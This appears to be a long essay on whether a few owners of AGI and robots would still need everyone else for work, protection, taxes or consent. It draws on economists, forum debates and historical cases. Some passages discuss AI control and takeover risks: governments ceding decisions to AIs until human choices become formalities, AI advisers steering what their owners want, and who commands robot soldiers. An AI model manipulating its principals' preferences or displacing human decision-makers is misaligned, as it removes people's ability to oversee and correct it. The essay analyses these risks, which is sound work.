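The share depends on whom the attendants have to pay. An attendant who rents her flat from an owner, eats food from his robot farm and buys his electricity gives most of her wage back to him. He already has all the attendants he wants, so he won't spend it to hire more. If her landlord, grocer and hairdresser are non-owners with suppliers of their own, the money can pass between many non-owners before it returns to him. If the owners compete and sell machine-made goods such as food for almost nothing, she can spend nearly all her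 wage on haircuts and music lessons, but if one owner controls all the housing, he can charge her whatever she can afford. In that case, higher wages for attendants might help the rest of the public less than a supply of land and energy that the owners don't control.

### Rank and obedience

An owner might still want human attendants as a sign of wealth, even if he had too many to meet. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen described rich households that kept servants in livery largely to show that they could afford them. A robot that did the work better would not replace such a servant, because the household employed the servant mainly for show.

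The economist Fred Hirsch, who introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), argued that economic growth can't give everyone more of such goods. If every owner doubles his staff, nobody moves up in rank, and each has a reason to double it again. Such a contest could in principle employ the whole world, but only if the owners chose to compete over how many people they employed. Trammell expects rich people to compete over sports teams, rockets and eventually wealth itself, and an owner could try to have more power stations than his neighbour without hiring anyone.

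Owners also need an audience to enjoy their rank, but they don't have to pay it. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, ran four experiments on how much more people want a thing when others can't have it. In one, they offered 100 people a print of a painting. When participants knew that 40 of them would be excluded at random, the median price they would pay rose by 50%. The researchers also auctioned a custom T-shirt, with bids capped at $15, according to Chicago Booth's *How Human Psychology Explains Exclusive Brands and Exclusionary Policies*. Four bidders who knew that two others had lost the chance to bid offered nearly 60% more on average than six bidders in an open auction.

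In another experiment, people didn't pay extra if they learned that those left out wanted the print less than they did, so the additional value came from other people's disappointment. Imas uses this kind of desire to explain why the rich would pay more for human-made things, but a robot could have printed the T-shirt, and the people who went without it received nothing for making it more desirable. Billionaires also spend a lot of time online trying to get other people to hear their thoughts, as Imas remarks, but their readers aren't paid for reading.

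Gordon Worley suggests in the comments on *The Autofac Era* that the rich might pay a UBI in return for fealty and compete for vassals. This would reach many more people than domestic service, because a vassal takes up none of his lord's time. If the 10,000 owners divided eight billion people among themselves, each would have 800,000 vassals, and paying each vassal $10,000 a year would cost an owner $8 billion a year. An owner with a self-sufficient machine economy might consider that a small price for winning the competition for vassals.

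The vassals would do best if they could change lords, because the lords would then have to compete for them. cousin_it replied that there would be no UBI and no right to choose a master. People without the power to threaten anyone would have nothing to bargain with, and an owner who enjoyed dominating others could do it by force, as masters have for most of history. Force would work less well for an owner who wanted sincere admiration rather than obedience, although he might not be able to tell whether the admiration he received was sincere.

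Even without force, people who live by pleasing others are not entirely free. In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns discusses "Nosedive", a *Black Mirror* episode in which everyone competes in a single ranking of likability. The essay suggests that an economy built on human presence needn't be like this, because different fields can have different standards. That is plausible when there are millions of customers, since a musician who bores one audience can look for another. But among 10,000 owners who know one another, a nurse who offends one household may find that none of the others will hire her. Even though her employer prefers a human to a machine, with 360 people waiting for her job she would have to accept the wage he offered and be careful what she said to him.

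## Whether the owners need the public for protection, revenue and consent

An owner can easily replace a nurse who offends him, but the police, judges and officials who protect his property could stop doing their jobs, and he would find them harder to replace. According to Premise 4, the owners could manage without them.

### People who can refuse

A king at war needs soldiers, and tax collectors to raise the money to pay them. Any of these people can refuse, run away, change sides or reveal secrets. If a coup needs 500 participants and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is less than 1%. With ten participants, it is about 90%. One commenter under *The benevolence of the butcher* argues that this is why nobody can secretly raise a private army in the United States, and adds that an army of machines wouldn't inform on its owner.

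Rulers have also made concessions to people they feared. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) draws on earlier research arguing that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power to prevent riots and strikes. Unrest threatened their safety and stopped their factories. Carvalho expects AI to weaken both motives, though he presents the resulting collapse of democracy as an unlikely extreme.

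*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives a broader explanation. Laine gives three reasons why states care more about their people than they did a few centuries ago. Enlightenment ideas gave individuals more moral weight. Societies became rich enough to help the poor and had better medicine. States also gained by looking after people, because free and educated workers made a country stronger than its rivals. Laine thinks AI would remove the third reason, though it would also make help cheaper and affect values in some complicated way.

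dr_s and a commenter disagreed about whether values would be enough. The commenter pointed out that some of the elite had sincerely supported reform, and that the old and the sick gained rights without going on strike. dr_s replied that many people disliked American slavery, but that it ended only after industry had made it obsolete and a war had been fought over it. The example is doubtful because slave plantations were still profitable when the Civil War began. Slavery ended against the planters' economic interests, though only through military force.

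### An army that cannot refuse

In *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, the Quartz version of his argument, Noah Smith traces the power of ordinary people to the gun. In 1400, he writes, the best soldier was a nobleman who had trained all his life to fight on horseback. Once guns arrived, a farmer with two weeks' training could shoot him off his horse. Rulers then had to motivate large numbers of ordinary men, and Smith thinks even Stalin and Mao needed some popular support for this reason. In Afghanistan and Iraq, guerrillas with cheap rifles could still make war very expensive for the United States.

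Smith expects this period to end when autonomous drones become cheaper than infantry at any scale. A government with such drones could ignore public opinion for ever, and the rich could refuse to pay taxes for the poor. He is less certain of this history than of his forecast, and allows that printing, capitalism or the sailing ship may have freed the peasants instead of the gun. In that case, replacing infantry with drones would matter less.

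When Smith wrote in 2014, drones were remote-controlled weapons. Cheap drones are now one of the main weapons of both armies in the Ukraine war, and some can follow a target on their own after an operator has chosen it. But people still build, transport, launch and repair them, and infantry still holds the ground. As of late 2026, no government could police a country with machines alone.

Cheap drones wouldn't necessarily favour the rich. Guns weakened the nobility because farmers could get them, and rebels might likewise get drones. Smith's forecast therefore also depends on premise 5, that the owners control the factories and the software.

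The owners also might not command the army. Paul Christiano told dr_s that the federal government would get involved if Elon Musk began building thousands of automated tanks for himself. Another commenter was more worried about presidents and generals. In his example, one administration automates much of the army without thinking hard about safeguards. A later president loses an election, claims fraud and stages a coup, needing only a few loyal people to do it. If the state has the robots, the owners need its protection, but that doesn't settle whether the state needs the public.

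### AI income and oil income

Smith also wrote that a country whose rich get everything from robots would resemble Saudi Arabia, which lives on oil. Drago developed this comparison into what he calls the intelligence curse. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from resources and little from taxing its people, so its government gains little revenue from better schools. Drago argues that AI would put every government in that position. Like an oilfield, AI takes a great deal of capital to develop, and the few companies and states that controlled it could earn money from it without the public.

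Parents might still want human teachers, Drago adds, but the government would have no financial reason to pay for the schools. He expects the curse to be worse than the one oil brings. Oil's owners have some reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out, and they need people to run the wells, the army and the ministries. AI doesn't run out, and it could do those jobs too.

His main example of a country that suffers from its resources is the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It has over $24 trillion worth of minerals in the ground, and about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But the country has also been through long and terrible wars, and minerals bring in no revenue until they are mined, so the example can't show how much of the poverty is due to the government's source of income.

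The series suggests watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country. By comparison, oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in Congo. Norway and Congo get nearly the same share of their revenue from resources, so that share can't explain why Norwegians live so much better than Congolese.

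Laine describes a much richer and more unequal Norway as the best outcome that AI is likely to bring by default. Norway had long been a democracy with an established civil service when it found oil in 1969, so its voters could decide how to use the money. They still can, and they still work and pay taxes. About 70% of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil. Norway is therefore evidence that a public with power can share in a resource, but not of what would happen to a public that had lost its economic importance.

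### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Two dictatorships, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, offer a better test. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the oil money.

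Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to the threats the rulers faced. They agree with Drago, who quotes them, that an oil ruler normally has little reason to spend money on his people. But they argue that he will if a mass movement threatens to overthrow him and he thinks he can buy off its supporters.

Sultan Said of Oman didn't think he needed the public. He believed Britain had lost India because it educated the people, and in 1968 his budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. By then a left-wing rebellion in the south had become a campaign to take over the whole country, and many rebels had joined because they were hungry. In July 1970 the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British help. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973.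 Qaboos also kept strengthening the army. Oil revenue paid for both the schools and the army, and by 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern worldwide. They compared countries that faced a serious mass movement with a mix of countries that didn't, weighted so that it had followed a similar path beforehand. The table shows their estimates, in percentage points, of how much a movement changed secondary school enrolment in the following 15 years, with the number of countries affected in brackets.

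| Aim of the movement | Oil-rich countries | Oil-poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| To take over the central government | +15.0 (9) | −0.5 (13) |
| To win independence or autonomy for a region | +0.4 (4) | −5.5 (6) |

The estimates of −0.5 and +0.4 are too small to distinguish from zero. On this evidence, schooling improved when a ruler had both a reason to win over the whole country and the money to do it. A ruler facing separatists had less reason to improve schools, because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own state.

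Nine countries is a small sample, and rebellions don't break out at random. Eibl and Hertog find the effect for left-wing movements but not for religious or fascist ones, perhaps because only the left clearly demanded redistribution. They also find that repression increased after every type of movement. Earlier studies mostly found that resource income harms health and education. Many of them compared oil states with equally rich countries without oil, which makes the oil states look worse than comparing them with their own past would.

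If oil rulers were generous because they feared rebellion, the analogy is worse for non-owners than Drago's version of it. Oman's ruler didn't much need his people's taxes either, but they could join the rebels. Smith's robots would remove that threat. A ruler with nothing to fear would probably act more like the ruler of Equatorial Guinea, unless he cared about his subjects.

Oman also offers some hope, because the schools and clinics outlasted the rebellion. Eibl and Hertog expect such programmes to last, partly because cutting them would give people a cause to unite around. That reason again depends on the ruler having something to fear, but Qaboos kept up the spending for decades after his army had won. A programme introduced under pressure can therefore last for most of a lifetime after the pressure has gone.

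Small concessions may be worse for a ruler than none. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, whereas handing over a small share can trigger it, and that payments made directly to people prevent it most effectively. Owners who could still be overthrown would therefore have a selfish reason to pay a substantial UBI, but a reliable robot army would remove that reason.

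### Oil wells without neighbours

Mining companies used to need far more people. *Seeing Like an Oil Company* (2005), by the anthropologist James Ferguson, describes the copper mines of Zambia, where the companies built towns for some 100,000 workers, eventually with schools, hospitals, cinemas and sports clubs. The miners formed a powerful union, and after independence in 1964 the government couldn't ignore them. Wages rose sharply, and in 1969 the state took 51% of the industry.

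When Ferguson was writing, Angola's oil industry needed almost nobody in Angola. It produced about a million barrels a day, nearly all of it offshore, and paid the government around $5 billion a year. It imported its equipment and hired foreigners on short contracts. These workers lived in a gated compound ringed by land mines from the civil war, and flew to and from the airport by helicopter so they never had to pass through the neighbouring town. Angola ranked 161st out of 173 countries on the United Nations human development index.

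War didn't keep investors away either. Ferguson cites a study of the mid-1990s which found that the five African countries with the most foreign investment were all in the riskiest category. Private security companies guarded the mines and oilfields, while aid organisations provided what services they could elsewhere. The worst case was Sudan, where the oil industry didn't need the people living on the land and they were in its way. Paramilitaries drove them off, and the land was later advertised to oil companies as uninhabited.

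These enclaves are the closest thing today to the owners' walled cities, and they show that a business can make a great deal of money among people it doesn't need. But they aren't self-sufficient. The oil company in Angola could do without Angolans only because it relied on engineers, factories and customers abroad. The owners would have to do without those people too, which brings the argument back to premise 1.

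### Whether law can replace mutual need

Christiano accepts premise 1 in the long run. He expects human labour to lose practically all its economic value, but he doesn't think the public would lose its power as a result. In a 2023 exchange, dr_s claimed that a UBI would depend on the owners' benevolence. Christiano replied that taxes don't depend on benevolence, because states collect them by threat of force. A state could also own the machines itself and wouldn't have to tax anybody. In a democracy, the voters decide who runs the state, whether or not they have jobs.

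dr_s answered that everyone puts up with the present arrangement because everyone needs everyone else. Companies need workers and customers, politicians need votes, and no state can kill most of its people without collapsing. Without that mutual need, dr_s wrote, the institutions might survive "for a while, out of inertia". The owners wouldn't have to stage a coup. They could lobby and influence regulators, and over the years people in power would notice that they could ignore the public without suffering for it.

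Christiano's best reply was to ask what keeps capitalists in power now. An owner's factory can't defend him, so he relies on his legal title and expects the police and the courts to take his side. A king is in much the same position, since his subjects could stop obeying him at any time. Christiano suggested that if people lost power whenever others could do without them, one might just as well predict that workers would inevitably take over the factories. He doubted that American democracy survives mainly because workers receive 60% of national income instead of nothing.

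dr_s objected that kings did lose their thrones when they lost their lords' trust, and that most of them disappeared or became figureheads once industry and firearms had made feudalism obsolete. Workers don't revolt today, dr_s added, because they have a fair amount to lose and would be risking their lives for an uncertain gain. Owners with obedient machines would risk almost nothing.

Christiano shows that people can keep power for a long time without being materially necessary, so the public wouldn't necessarily lose everything as soon as it lost its jobs. But dr_s's argument doesn't require the loss to be quick. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that the people in charge abolish the public's vote or its income, and that nothing would then force them to restore it. The chance that both survive is about 49% after 35 years and 13% after a century. Neither writer offers such a figure,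 and the true risk could be far lower or higher. dr_s also gives a reason to think that losses would be harder to reverse, because a public that can't strike or revolt has few ways to win its rights back.

They also disagree about what obedient machines would do to the law. Christiano expects such machines to strengthen formal power. Suppose a country's robot soldiers accept an order only if both the president and the legislature have approved it. A president could not then use them to arrest the legislature, whereas today he might find enough soldiers willing to do it. But if the robots obey the president alone, there will be no officer to refuse his orders. The result depends on who can give the robots orders, and people would have to settle this before robots replaced human soldiers.

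Christiano acknowledges several problems, including that an AI system is harder for an army to inspect than a tank, and that the possibility of revolt has been a useful check on governments. He expects that tax systems may change only when absolutely necessary. Carvalho foresees trouble at that point, because income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help, and the government would have to bargain with the AI companies for money. It could threaten them with force, but they might supply the systems that its army and ministries ran on, and they would expect a say in how it spent the money.

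The public in other countries would be in an even weaker position. A government can send the police to a data centre on its own territory, but Carvalho points out that an American AI company could move its foreign profits to a tax haven. The company could also threaten to cut off a country that had come to depend on its AI. Christiano's defence therefore works best for voters in a democracy that has the machines within its borders. According to Laine, only about 13% of the world's people live in a liberal democracy.

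### Whether anyone needs the owners

Vladimir Nesov objected to cousin_it that machines that don't need the public may not need the owners either. Fernando Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* explains how the owners might lose their property.

He pictures a pyramid in about 2036. AIs and robots at the bottom do all the work, and the state at the top controls the weapons. Between them is a very thin layer of shareholders, who contribute nothing. When a war begins, the state wants the shareholders' factories. The shareholders sue, but they have no army and nobody depends on them, so the state arrests them and takes their shares, and the AIs keep making missiles, now for the state.

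Today, a state that seizes property usually harms itself, because people stop investing and working hard when they expect to lose the proceeds. Borretti argues that property owners would lose this protection, because AIs would work just as hard whoever owned them. He compares AIs to bees, which go back to work after the beekeeper has taken the honey.

The story's weak point is its assumption that the rich have little political power, which Borretti calls the crux. Long before a war, owners could use their money to choose the government, or they could join it. Carvalho describes AI companies merging with the security services until company and state can't be told apart. In that case, the same few people might own the companies and control the weapons.

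Even if Borretti is right, the public might gain nothing, because generals and ministers who had seized the machines would need the public no more than the shareholders did. dr_s made a similar point to Christiano, that it matters less who the big players are than that most people aren't among them.

Expropriation would help the public only if the public controlled the state. The end of the owners' usefulness, which Borretti treats as a disaster for everyone, would also make them much easier to tax. Voters today have to worry that a very high tax on profits will discourage the people who build and run companies. If machines did that work regardless of the tax, a democracy that still commanded its army could take most of the owners' income with little loss of production.

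Borretti doesn't expect any human government to last, however. People need sleep and take time to read a report, so a country that waited for its president to approve every decision would lose to one that let its AIs decide. Governments would therefore hand more and more decisions to AIs. Eventually the leaders would be choosing from lists the AIs wrote, and their choices would be a formality.

dr_s's assumption that AGI levels off near human ability is less help here, because this process needs no rebellion. An AI of only human ability that never slept could still make a human commander the slowest part of an army. But a leader can delegate the conduct of a war without giving up the decision to end it. Borretti's forecast requires countries to compete so hard that none can afford even that much human control, and an agreement between them, or a lasting victory by one, could relieve the pressure.

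Another commenter under *The benevolence of the butcher* compared humans ruling over AIs to kings, who often survived because removing one would have started a war over who came next. If there were many separate AIs, each might likewise prefer to keep obeying people rather than fight all the others. This could protect human rule without protecting any particular owner, since an elected parliament would settle disputes between AIs at least as well as a billionaire.

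### What the economic models leave out

The models in the earlier sections assume that the owners keep their property. Restrepo counts the income from computing power as income for whoever owns it, and Saint-Paul gives his oligarchs all the political power from the start. In February 2026 Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, criticised economists for assuming, without saying so, that such features of today's world would carry over into a world with AGI. He pointed out that a property right is often an entry in a database run by a state or a company. Anyone who assumes that property will be secure is also assuming something about who governs and who has the weapons.

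He had similar doubts about other basic concepts. Like Steven Byrnes, he thought AGI might not fit the division between capital and labour. Economists also treat people and firms as distinct competitors, but one AI could run as a thousand copies or merge with another. If AIs owned property and had goals of their own, their spending might count as consumption too.

Kulveit showed how quickly such doubts add up by imagining an analysis that ignores ten questions, any of which could reverse its conclusion. If the usual answer to each has a 60% chance of being right, and the questions are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6%. But someone who is right about who controls the army is more likely to be right about property, and two mistakes can cancel out. Kulveit also didn't object to narrow models presented with a clear statement of where they apply. Kalecki's equation still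 shows that owners can make profits without workers' spending, provided they remain owners.

Kulveit's most awkward question for premise 5 is whether AIs would shape what the owners want. Economists usually take preferences as given. He compared people living with much more capable AIs to a five-year-old, whose parents can usually change what she wants, often just by telling her something she didn't know. An owner might give every order himself and still want only what his AI advisers had led him to want. If AGI had only human ability, he would be more like a king whose courtiers could decide what news reached him.

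## How everyone else would live

Suppose the owners keep control of their machines and no longer need other people's work, purchases or loyalty. The other eight billion people would still know how to farm, build, nurse and teach, and they would still want food, houses and care from one another. If the owners moved to Mars with their robots, nobody would expect the rest of humanity to starve. The best reply to the gloomy conclusion is that even if the owners needed nobody else, this would not do other people much harm.

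### A separate economy

Philip Trammell gives an economist's version of the reply in his Forethought essay. He writes that in the simplest models, wages rise once machines can do everything people can. People can still do the work they did before, and unless the machines are better at everything by exactly the same factor, people can gain by trading with them. Similarly, Italians earn more than they would if they were alone in the world, although the rest of the world earns far more than Italy does. But Trammell also thinks that wages could fall to zero, partly because customers' time is limited. Restrepo finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, but this result also depends on their being able to form a separate economy.

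Such an economy would have enough people, since eight billion could easily sustain modern industry if Quiggin is right that one billion could. But they would also need copper, farmland, electricity and machine tools. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI* points out that a farmer with no land, tractor or seeds isn't very productive. The owners on Mars would have left all these things behind. Owners who stayed on Earth might want them, and the reply works only if non-owners can keep them.

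### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often answer fears about automation with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose a woman can bake 2 loaves or sew 1 shirt in an hour, while a robot can bake 20 loaves or sew 40 shirts. In the time it takes to bake one loaf, the robot could sew 2 shirts, while the woman could sew only half a shirt. If she and the robot's owner trade one loaf for one shirt, she can bake for an hour and end up with 2 shirts instead of 1, and the owner gives up 1 shirt for each loaf instead of 2.

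Noah Smith, who also predicted the robot lords, applies this to medicine in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour's appointment and a human doctor produces $200. But if the same computing power could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, using it as a doctor would be wasteful, so the human keeps the job. Smith argues that cheaper computing wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for computing power.

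The woman in the example gains from trade, but she may not earn enough to live on. An hour of her work is worth 2 loaves. If her family's food, rent and fuel cost the equivalent of 3 loaves for every hour she can work, she can't pay for them. She also had free flour and an oven in the example. If the owners want the wheat fields for something else, and flour becomes so expensive that the flour in each loaf costs nine-tenths of what the loaf is worth, she earns only 0.2 loaves an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in baking and does better with trade than without it.

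A commenter under *AGI will not make labor worthless* objected that comparative advantage alone "doesn’t mean you get to eat". *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise finds no economic law that guarantees enough jobs, or pay above any particular level. Smith largely accepts this. His doctor is safe only if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of chips. If owners could always turn more energy into more computing, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or food. He doubts this will happen, because chip plants have been getting more expensive much faster than energy has, and he expects governments to step in. When he republished the article in 2026, he said it could be read as a case for limiting the land and energy that data centres use.

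### Barnett's argument about wages

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Epoch AI article on subsistence wages, starts from a formula that economists commonly use for a whole economy:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital, and W is land or any other resource that investment can't increase. A is productivity, which rises as technology improves. The exponents show how much each input matters, and they add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker adds to output, which here is aY/L.

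AGI counts as labour in this formula because it can do anything a worker can. Suppose a is 0.6, and human and AI labour together grow a hundredfold while everything else stays the same. Output rises about 16-fold, but 100 times as many workers share the same tools and land, so the wage falls to 100^(−0.4), or about 16%, of its original level. Productivity would have to rise at least 6.3-fold to keep wages from falling.

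The machines would also build more factories and roads, which would make each worker more productive. If b is 0.3, c is 0.1 and capital grows a hundredfold too, the wage falls only to 63% of its starting level, and productivity has to rise only 1.6-fold to make up for it. This removes much of the short-run worry, and Barnett himself thinks wages may rise for many years after AGI arrives. But fixed resources matter more in the long run. If labour and capital grow a millionfold, the wage falls to 25%, and productivity has to quadruple to make up for it.

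History seems to support the optimists. The world has about eight times as many people as in 1800, and they are much better paid. Barnett attributes this to technology improving faster than the population grew, which had rarely happened before the Industrial Revolution. He doesn't think this can continue for ever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, each additional machine would push wages down a little further. When only humans work, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because hungry workers die and labour becomes scarcer. But wages could stay below subsistence if machines cost less to run than a person needs to live on.

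In January 2025 he made a rough guess that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. This guess was only about wages, and he expected most people to live comfortably on investments, welfare and charity.

Another possible reply is that AI is a kind of capital and would raise wages as machines did in the industrial era. If capital (K) grows a hundredfold and labor (L) stays the same, the wage roughly quadruples. But industrial machines still needed workers, and under premise 1 AI would not.

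cousin_it thinks the important figure is how many hours of work it takes to pay for the land one needs to live. Barnett's formula gives the answer. The rent on a unit of land is cY/W, so in hours of work it is

(cY/W) / (aY/L) = (c/a) × (L/W)

The price of land, measured in hours of work, therefore doesn't depend on output, productivity or capital. If labour grows a hundredfold, a plot of land takes 100 times as many hours of work to pay for, however good the technology becomes. But technology can reduce the amount of land a person needs. World grain yields per hectare have roughly tripled since the early 1960s, and AGI might raise them much further. Data centres could also go in deserts or at sea, where few people want to live.

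Under the formula, some non-owners would gain and others would lose. In the first example, where only labour grows, a worker's wage falls to 16% of its original level, but the rent on a field rises about 16-fold. A worker who owns a few fields could end up better off, while a neighbour who rents his would be ruined.

### Modest owners and insatiable ones

How much land and energy the owners would take depends almost entirely on how much they want. The world uses about 600 exajoules of energy a year, which averages 19 terawatts, or about 2.4 kilowatts per person. A large private jet in flight burns fuel at a rate of 10 megawatts or more. If each of the 10,000 owners used 10 megawatts continuously, together they would use 0.1 terawatts, or about 0.5% of the present total. If the industry supplying them were so inefficient at this small scale that it needed ten times as much, the share would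 still be only 5%.

The next table converts this into land, assuming solar panels supply an average of 0.1 megawatts per hectare. The last column shows how long a machine economy that started at the owners' level would take to reach each row's level if it doubled every two years. That doubling time is close to Binder's estimate for an economy that also produces goods for consumption.

| | Average power (terawatts) | Land for solar panels | Years of doubling |
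|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 owners in extreme comfort | 0.1 | 1 million hectares | 0 |
| Eight billion people today | 19 | 190 million hectares | 15 |
| Panels on an area equal to all cropland | 160 | 1.6 billion hectares | 21 |
| Panels on all land outside Antarctica | 1,300 | 13 billion hectares | 27 |

One million hectares is a square 100 kilometres on each side, and the owners could put it in a desert. If they used only that much land, non-owners would hardly notice them. But a machine economy that kept doubling would run out of land on Earth within a generation, unless it moved into space or somebody stopped it.

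The original claim, that the owners would need only energy and materials, is therefore hard to reconcile with the prediction that everyone else would be destitute. If the owners need little, they leave nearly everything to others. To leave others destitute simply by taking resources, they would have to want far more than they could ever consume, and it would then be odd to describe their needs as easily met. The gloomy version is plausible only if the owners want no more work from other people but have no limit on the land and power they want.

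Some owners might never stop wanting more. Rivalry could drive them, and cousin_it treats growth as a good that a company can pursue without limit. Trammell lists other wants that might never run out, including longer life, research into new pleasures, and philanthropy. If capital could be turned into happy artificial minds, an owner who believed that more happiness is always better might value each new mind as much as the last, and could take everyone's farmland in order to do good.

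Not all the owners would have to be like this. If 9,999 of them were content but one started with 10 megawatts and doubled his use every two years, he would overtake humanity's present consumption in about 42 years. The others would have the means to stop him, though, and more reason to do so as his use grew.

### Withdraw, trade, outbid or seize

The owners could treat everyone else in several ways, and real owners might mix them. In the mildest, they withdraw with their desert, mines and robots and ignore the rest of the world. The harm to non-owners then depends on what the owners take with them. In the formula with exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, people who kept only a tenth of their capital and land would produce about 40% as much as before. They could gradually rebuild the capital, but not the land. Once capital had returned to its old ratio to output,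 production would be back to about 72% of its original level. These figures understate the loss because the formula assumes that labour and machines can replace almost any amount of land, whereas a country that lost nine-tenths of its fields might not be able to feed itself.

Withdrawal would also suit some people much better than others. A village with good soil could manage, but more than half of humanity lives in towns and cities and depends on food, fuel and water from elsewhere. Rushkoff describes a vision in which the technology elite leaves most people disenfranchised, above all city dwellers. A separate economy for city dwellers would need working farms and power stations, and people to own and run them.

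Everyone else would do better still, at least at first, if the owners traded with them. The economist Arnold Kling, in *If you are worried about inequality now*, quoted Smith's description of robot lords and thought they were unlikely to simply repress everyone else. One of his readers asked why robot lords would guard huge farms if not to sell the food to the ragged masses outside. Another thought a handful of benevolent lords would be enough to make life fairly pleasant for most people. An owner might trade food for land, minerals, songs or personal service, and nobody has to accept an offer that makes them worse off.

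Over time, though, trade can leave people with less to fall back on. If robot farms sell grain for next to nothing, local farmers will stop growing it, and their children won't learn how. If the owners later find a better use for their fields, the separate economy will have to start again from very little. A family that sells its land is also paid only once. If it buys shares in the owners' companies, it may keep up with them, but if it spends the money on living costs, the next generation will have nothing to sell except labour.

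The elite could outbid everyone else for land without any ill will. A hectare that yields 11 tonnes of maize a year at $170 a tonne, both close to recent American averages, brings in about $1,900. The same hectare covered with half a megawatt of solar panels running at 20% of capacity would generate about 880 megawatt-hours a year, worth $35,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour. That is nearly 19 times as much revenue, but the panels cost around half a million dollars at today's prices, and paying for them can use up nearly all of it. A solar company therefore can't offer the landowner 19 times a farmer's rent. If robots made and installed the panels for a tenth of the cost, more than $30,000 a year could be left over to bid for the land, provided that demand from the machines kept the price of electricity up. No maize farmer could match that unless the price of maize rose enormously, which would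 hurt the people who eat it.

cousin_it's small animals offered twigs for water and lost it in just this way. Smith gives examples with people in them. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and in India the growing of cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions in the late nineteenth century. In both cases the market sent local resources to richer people far away.

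A landowner who accepts such a bid profits greatly. The world has several hundred million small farms, so the gains could in principle be widespread. But many small farmers have no secure title to their land and could lose it without being paid.

The elite could also seize land, which differs from outbidding others for it mainly in who gets the money. Owners with modest wants would have little reason to seize more than the sites they needed, but insatiable ones might prefer seizure to paying rising prices if their robots made it cheap. This also answers the question from Kling's reader, since the robot lords might guard the farms for the land rather than the food. Kling expected people with drone armies to end up fighting each other, in which case land would change hands regardless of what its inhabitants had agreed to.

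### Horses and Highlanders

The decline of working horses is the favourite precedent in this debate. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the number of horses in the United States had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960. Tractors and lorries had become better at nearly all the work horses did. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, opens by asking when humans will become like horses, and finds the early data mixed, although payroll records show falling employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI.

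Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, and according to Smith, feed had become cheaper. But the city land for their stables and the people who looked after them were worth more in other uses, so a horse's work no longer covered the cost of keeping it. Barnett fears the same for people.

The economist John Horton doubts that the comparison with horses applies to low-skilled workers. He argues that horses were replaced because they could do only one thing, whereas most low-skilled jobs now require a mixture of abilities. This is a good reason to doubt that today's robots will replace cleaners, but it no longer holds if machines can do the whole mixture. A better objection is that AGI could lower the cost of most things people need to live, whereas motor vehicles didn't make it cheaper to hire grooms to look after horses. Horses also couldn't own their stables, trade with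 one another or vote, and people stopped breeding them. The precedent shows what can happen to workers who have no property or rights. Most people outside the elite today have some of both, and their future depends on whether they keep them.

The Highland Clearances are a closer match, because the people who lost their livelihoods were human. Scottish clan chiefs had long valued tenants partly as soldiers. After the Jacobite rising was defeated at Culloden in 1746, the British state ended private armies, and a chief's land became mainly a source of rent. From the later eighteenth century, landlords found that sheep farmers would pay more than the existing tenants could. Over the following decades they evicted many thousands of families who had farmed the glens for generations but didn't own the land.

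On the coast and the islands, landlords could make money from kelp, seaweed that workers burned to get alkali for soap and glass. This took a great deal of labour, and landlords backed an 1803 act that made emigration more expensive so that their workers would stay. When the kelp trade collapsed in the 1820s, landlords no longer needed this labour, and many decided that they had too many tenants and began to encourage or force them to leave.

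Some rich landlords also cleared tenants off their land. The family that carried out the most notorious clearances, in Sutherland, was one of the richest in Britain. It spent heavily on what it regarded as improvements, including new settlements for the people it had moved, but the tenants still lost their farms.

The comparison fails because the tenants had somewhere else to go. Many found work in the mills of Glasgow or land in Canada, often at the expense of the people already living there. They could leave because somebody elsewhere still wanted their labour. If machines did all the work everywhere, evicted people could not find jobs like those in Glasgow, and they would need either unclaimed land or an income that didn't depend on work.

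### What it would cost to support everyone

That income could be cheap to provide. World output is about $115 trillion a year. Suppose the owners or their governments paid each of the world's eight billion people either $1,100 a year, roughly the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, or $10,000 a year. The table shows the cost as a share of output, at today's prices.

| World output | $1,100 per person | $10,000 per person |
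|---|---|---|
| As today | 7.7% | 70% |
| 10 times as large | 0.8% | 7% |
| 100 times as large | 0.08% | 0.7% |

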